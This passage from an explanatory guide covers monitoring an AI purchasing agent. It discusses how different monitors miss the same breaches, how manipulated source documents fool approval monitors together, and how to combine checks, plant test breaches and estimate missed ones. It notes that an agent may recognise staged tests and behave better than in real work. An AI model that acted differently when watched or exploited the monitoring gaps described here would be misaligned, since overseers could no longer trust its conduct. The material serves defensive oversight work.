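| 5 | 0.2% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 17.6% | 6.6% |

The 17.6% limit is therefore the highest that fits the results for two monitors, and the true limit could be lower. To find out, the company would need to test at least three monitors on the same breaches. Ten correlated monitors would miss 17.6% of breaches if the common-cause model is right and 6.6% if breaches only vary in difficulty. Ten independent monitors would miss almost none.

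Ghanem and Al-Bander also used the common-cause model to calculate what share of missed faults a conventional internal audit would find and report. In their example, a company's own audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. This audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, counting only faults that the logs can show.

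The 5.9% is calculated from assumed values, and nobody has measured it. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that each agent misses 10% of faults and that shared causes account for 90% of those misses. Under these assumptions, the second agent catches 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. They also assumed that the team reports 60% of what the agent catches, which reduces the figure to 5.9%. Other plausible values for the shared-cause and reporting figures give results between 2.0% and 15.7%. The calculation supports using a different model for the audit, but a company can't use it to predict how many breaches its own audit will find.

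### Programs and models that fail together

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems ran two or more separately written programs and compared their outputs, assuming that different programmers would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

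Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million test cases. The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the cases, while only about 126 such cases would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two cases, eight versions failed.

The shared failures weren't confined to one university, and the specification didn't seem to have caused them. In one case, programmers had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one checked only for an angle of zero degrees, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

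The experiment involved one small program, and Knight and Leveson don't conclude that multiple versions are useless. But it shows that two monitors can miss the same breaches even if they have no components in common. For example, two companies could build separate monitors for rule (a) and both forget that the agent can split an order between two subsidiaries of one supplier.

Language models that judge text also make many of the same mistakes as one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items,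 whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Ghanem and Al-Bander fitted their model to this panel and found that shared causes could account for up to 46% of a judge's misses. In the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, the corresponding range is roughly 0.5% to 5% for electronic safety systems of diverse design. The comparison is only rough, because judging sentences is a different task from auditing an agent.

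More capable models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Although they came from three different companies, the three models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

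Low correlation alone is a poor basis for choosing monitors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the effective number, which measures how much independent information a panel's average contains, rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The effective number doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that panels of code monitors chosen for low correlation did no better than the single best monitor, since weak monitors often disagree because they make different mistakes.

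Correlated judges can also mislead a company that is comparing two versions of its agent. If ten judges each review the same 100 cases, the company should calculate its uncertainty from the 100 cases rather than the 1,000 votes. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, treating each vote as a separate observation made a difference look statistically significant when a test that counted each case once did not.

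### Different records matter as much as different models

Monitors also fail together when they read the same false record. Zanolini (2026) tested this in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* with simulated payments, a task close to the purchasing agent's. The study paired each of four small models with each of three sources of evidence: the invoice email, the company's own record of the vendor, and the vendor's website. Each of the twelve resulting monitors read one source and approved or rejected the payment.

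Some payments were fraudulent, and attackers could manipulate a source or the explanation that came with the payment. Whenever an attack reliably got monitors to approve a fraud, all of those monitors read the same source. Monitors running different models were fooled together if they read the same document, while monitors that read other sources still caught the fraud. Larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern. However, misleading text could make the small models reject correct payments whichever source they read.

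Zanolini therefore counted sources instead of votes, and let a payment through only if monitors from at least two sources approved it. This rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% and stopped fraud equally well.

Under one attack, only the monitors of a single source still approved a correct payment, and no rule for combining the twelve monitors could let that payment through while staying safe against fraud. Adding a fixed program that compares the payment with the vendor record solved the problem for all the attacks in the study. This supports keeping at least one check that doesn't interpret text. However, the payments were artificial, and Zanolini assumed that the original request was legitimate. The program would miss a case where someone with real authority asks the agent to buy pumps that nobody needs, because every record would match.

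For rule (a), the company could give one monitor access to the ordering system, another access to the mail server and a third access to the suppliers' invoices. Three different models that all read the same forged approval would be much less useful.

### What to do when channels disagree

The company also has to decide whether to act on an alert from any single channel or only when two channels agree. It can also run a check that takes few resources on every case, and send only the flagged cases to one that takes more.

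The table shows the results for two channels that each miss 30% of breaches and wrongly flag 5% of compliant purchases. Both kinds of error have a correlation of 0.5 between the channels. The first channel checks an order within five minutes. The second normally reviews it overnight but takes half an hour on request.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | When the company acts on an order placed at 9:00 |
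|---|---|---|---|
| Act on any alert | 19.5% | 7.4% | 9:05 if the first channel catches it, otherwise the next morning |
| Require agreement | 40.5% | 2.6% | The next morning |
| Escalate from cheap to costly | 40.5% | 2.6% | 9:35 |

Acting on any alert misses only the breaches that both channels miss, but it also produces every false alarm that either channel raises. Requiring both channels to agree leaves only the false alarms they share, but misses every breach that either channel misses, which is 30% + 30% − 19.5% = 40.5%. If the channels were independent, they would disagree more often and this rule would miss 51%. Requiring agreement can still be attractive when breaches are rare and most alerts are therefore false.

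Escalation has the same error rates as agreement, because a case still needs both flags. It is faster and cheaper, because the costly check reads only the purchases that the cheap check flags. To reduce misses, the company can make the cheap check more sensitive. If the cheap check missed only 5% of breaches, the two checks together would miss between 30% and 35%, whatever the correlation. The lower limit is 30% because the costly check would still miss that share of breaches.

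Even so, escalation is worthwhile only if the second check can correct the first one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic judge, grade work against a list of criteria. The two made many of the same errors, and passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains. This is another reason to give the second check extra information, such as the manager's calendar or the supplier's confirmation.

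If a second check misses the same breaches as the first and also stops some legitimate cases, it can slightly raise the share of breaches among the cases that pass. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis of this effect by Taiko Toeda. Suppose 100 of 1,000 purchases lack approval, and the first check lets through 30 of these and 855 compliant ones. Breaches then make up 3.4% of what passes. If the second check misses the same 30 and wrongly stops 5% of the remaining compliant purchases, it delays about 43 good orders, catches no additional breaches, and raises that share to 3.6%.

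It makes sense to choose the rule based on what the company will do next. Any alert can be enough to hold an order for an hour, but the company should have evidence from two separate records before it switches off the purchasing agent or accuses its provider. It should also review single alerts later, even those it didn't act on, since they may be the only sign of a breach that the other channel can't detect.

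### Channels for the three rules

For the purchasing agent, the company could divide the work as follows.

| | Rule (a): approval | Rule (b): notice of delay | Rule (c): personnel files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | A program compares orders with approvals | A clock starts when news of a delay arrives | A program watches the archive's access log |
| Check on different data | The invoice agent compares invoices with approvals | The supplier's agent confirms whether a notice arrived | A model looks for personnel data in the agent's trace |
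| Question to the agent | Did you agree to buy anything outside the ordering system? | Did you learn of a delay that you haven't passed on? | Did any search return personnel data? |
| What auditors sample | Payments to suppliers, including small ones | Changes to the warehouse's schedule | Files that the agent saved or sent |
| When to act | Hold the order on any alert | Send a reminder before the 48 hours end | Suspend access to the archive on any alert |
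| What every channel might miss | A purchase split between two related suppliers | A delay that somebody mentioned only by phone | A personnel file stored under a misleading name |

For rule (a), invoices are a good second source because they come from outside the company and also cover purchases made by email. But they arrive late, so the program that compares orders with approvals is still the best chance of cancelling the pump order.

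For rule (b), the clock and the supplier's agent use different data, but both miss the breach if nobody recorded the news of the delay. The clock never starts, and the supplier's agent has no information that a notice was due. Auditors can find such cases by working backwards from changes in the warehouse's schedule.

For rule (c), restricting access remains the best protection. The archive's log records every file opened there, but not the opening of a copy left in a shared folder. The second check therefore searches the agent's trace for content from the archive's files. The reviewing model will need access to some personal data to do this, so the company should limit who can read its alerts.

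### Planting known breaches

The company can measure joint misses only with breaches that it knows about independently of its channels. It could plant such breaches by copying 200 compliant purchases from old records, removing the approval from each copy, and mixing the copies into the data that both channels receive. Somebody outside the two teams would keep a list of the planted copies, so that nobody contacts a supplier about an order that never existed.

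Suppose the monitoring service and the second model produce these results:

| | Second model catches it | Second model misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service catches it | 119 | 21 | 140 |
| Service misses it | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Each channel misses 60 of the 200 planted breaches, or 30%. Both channels miss the same 39, or 19.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. With 200 cases, chance alone could move the joint miss rate between about 15% and 25%.

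The company can then estimate how many real breaches it has missed. The two channels together caught 161 of the 200 planted breaches, or 80.5%. If the channels found 80 real breaches in the same quarter, the total was probably about 99, so they missed about 19. This estimate assumes that real breaches are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

The 39 breaches that both channels missed are the most useful part of the test. If 30 of them were purchases by email, the company should connect the mail server rather than add a third model, which would miss them too if it had the same data. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share before deciding how to combine their votes.

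### How planted breaches mislead

People can plant only the kinds of breach they have thought of. If nobody imagined that the agent might split an order between two subsidiaries, the test contains no such order, and the measured miss rate doesn't reflect how often the service misses them. The measured rate also depends on the proportion of each kind of breach in the test. Suppose the service misses 10% of unapproved orders in the ordering system and 90% of those by email. A test with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 50%, but if nine in ten real breaches happen by email, the actual rate is 82%. The company should report a separate miss rate for each kind of breach.

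Planted cases may also be too easy to recognise, for example because they have round amounts, invented suppliers or identical wording. A monitor could then flag them because they look odd, and an auditor who notices the test may read more carefully than usual. Before using the cases, the company can ask someone who hasn't seen the list to separate them from real purchases. If that person does much better than guessing, the cases need to be more realistic.

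Altered records test monitors and auditors without involving the agent. Testing whether the agent breaks a rule or reports its own breach requires a staged situation, such as a supplier offering faster delivery if the agent skips approval. The agent might recognise the test and behave better than it does in real work. The company would then underestimate how often the agent breaks the rule and overestimate how often it reports its breaches. The company could also overestimate how often the agent breaks the rule, because an agent that believes the order isn't real may see no harm in skipping approval.

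A staged case is harder for the agent to recognise if it is based on a real purchase and arrives through the usual mailbox at a normal time. The company can also search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested. It should calculate the results with and without the runs that contain them, since the remaining runs may not be typical either. The agent may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the company can compare its conduct in staged cases with its conduct in a random sample of real purchases.

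A clean result from staged cases is weak evidence against rare breaches. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a single test should change one's belief that an AI model is safe. A modest test with no failures can be strong evidence of safety for common kinds of harm, but below a certain rate of harm, no feasible test is large enough. The eight sets of tests Kaur examined had enough cases for frequent harms but too few, by several orders of magnitude, for rare catastrophic ones. The company can therefore use staged cases to check whether its agent routinely skips approvals, but not to show that the agent will never send out the personnel archive.

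### Estimating from two sets of finds

The company can also estimate how many breaches it missed without planting any, by comparing what two channels found. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose the monitoring service finds 60 breaches and an audit of the same runs finds 40, of which 24 also appear among the service's 60. The service thus found 24 of the auditors' 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all breaches, its 60 finds imply a total of 100. In general,

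estimated total = finds of the first × finds of the second / finds in common.

The two channels found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different breaches, so an estimated 24 remain undetected. The number found by both channels is also 24, but only by coincidence. Chance alone could put the total between about 80 and 120.

The estimate is reliable only if the audit is independent of the service. Auditors who see the service's alerts will tend to find the same breaches, so they should work without seeing the alerts. Both channels must also define and count breaches in the same way. If the service counts a split order as two breaches and the auditors count it as one, they can't match their lists. Someone also has to remove false alarms before making the estimate, because a false alarm that only one channel raises looks like a breach the other missed and inflates the total.

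When two channels tend to miss the same breaches, the estimate is too low, sometimes by a lot. Of the 200 planted breaches, each channel caught 140, including 119 that both caught, so the formula gives a total of 140 × 140 / 119, or about 165. Together the channels found 161 different breaches, which implies that they missed only about 4, but they missed 39. A large overlap can mean that the channels have caught nearly everything, or that both find the easy breaches and miss the hard ones.

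If the channels specialise, the estimate will instead be too high. For example, if the service covers mainly the ordering system and the auditors mainly read emails, they will find few of the same breaches. Comparing the channels separately for each kind of purchase helps correct this, but it doesn't account for breaches that neither channel can detect, such as a purchase agreed by phone that never reached either set of records.

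Evidence that arrives later can reveal whether an estimate was too low. In the example, the two channels together found an estimated 76% of all breaches. Suppose suppliers' invoices, checked without using either channel's list, then reveal 20 unapproved purchases from the same period. If the estimate is right, the channels should already have found about 15 of them. If they found only eight, the company probably has many more unseen breaches than the estimated 24, and the 12 missed purchases are the best place to start looking for why.
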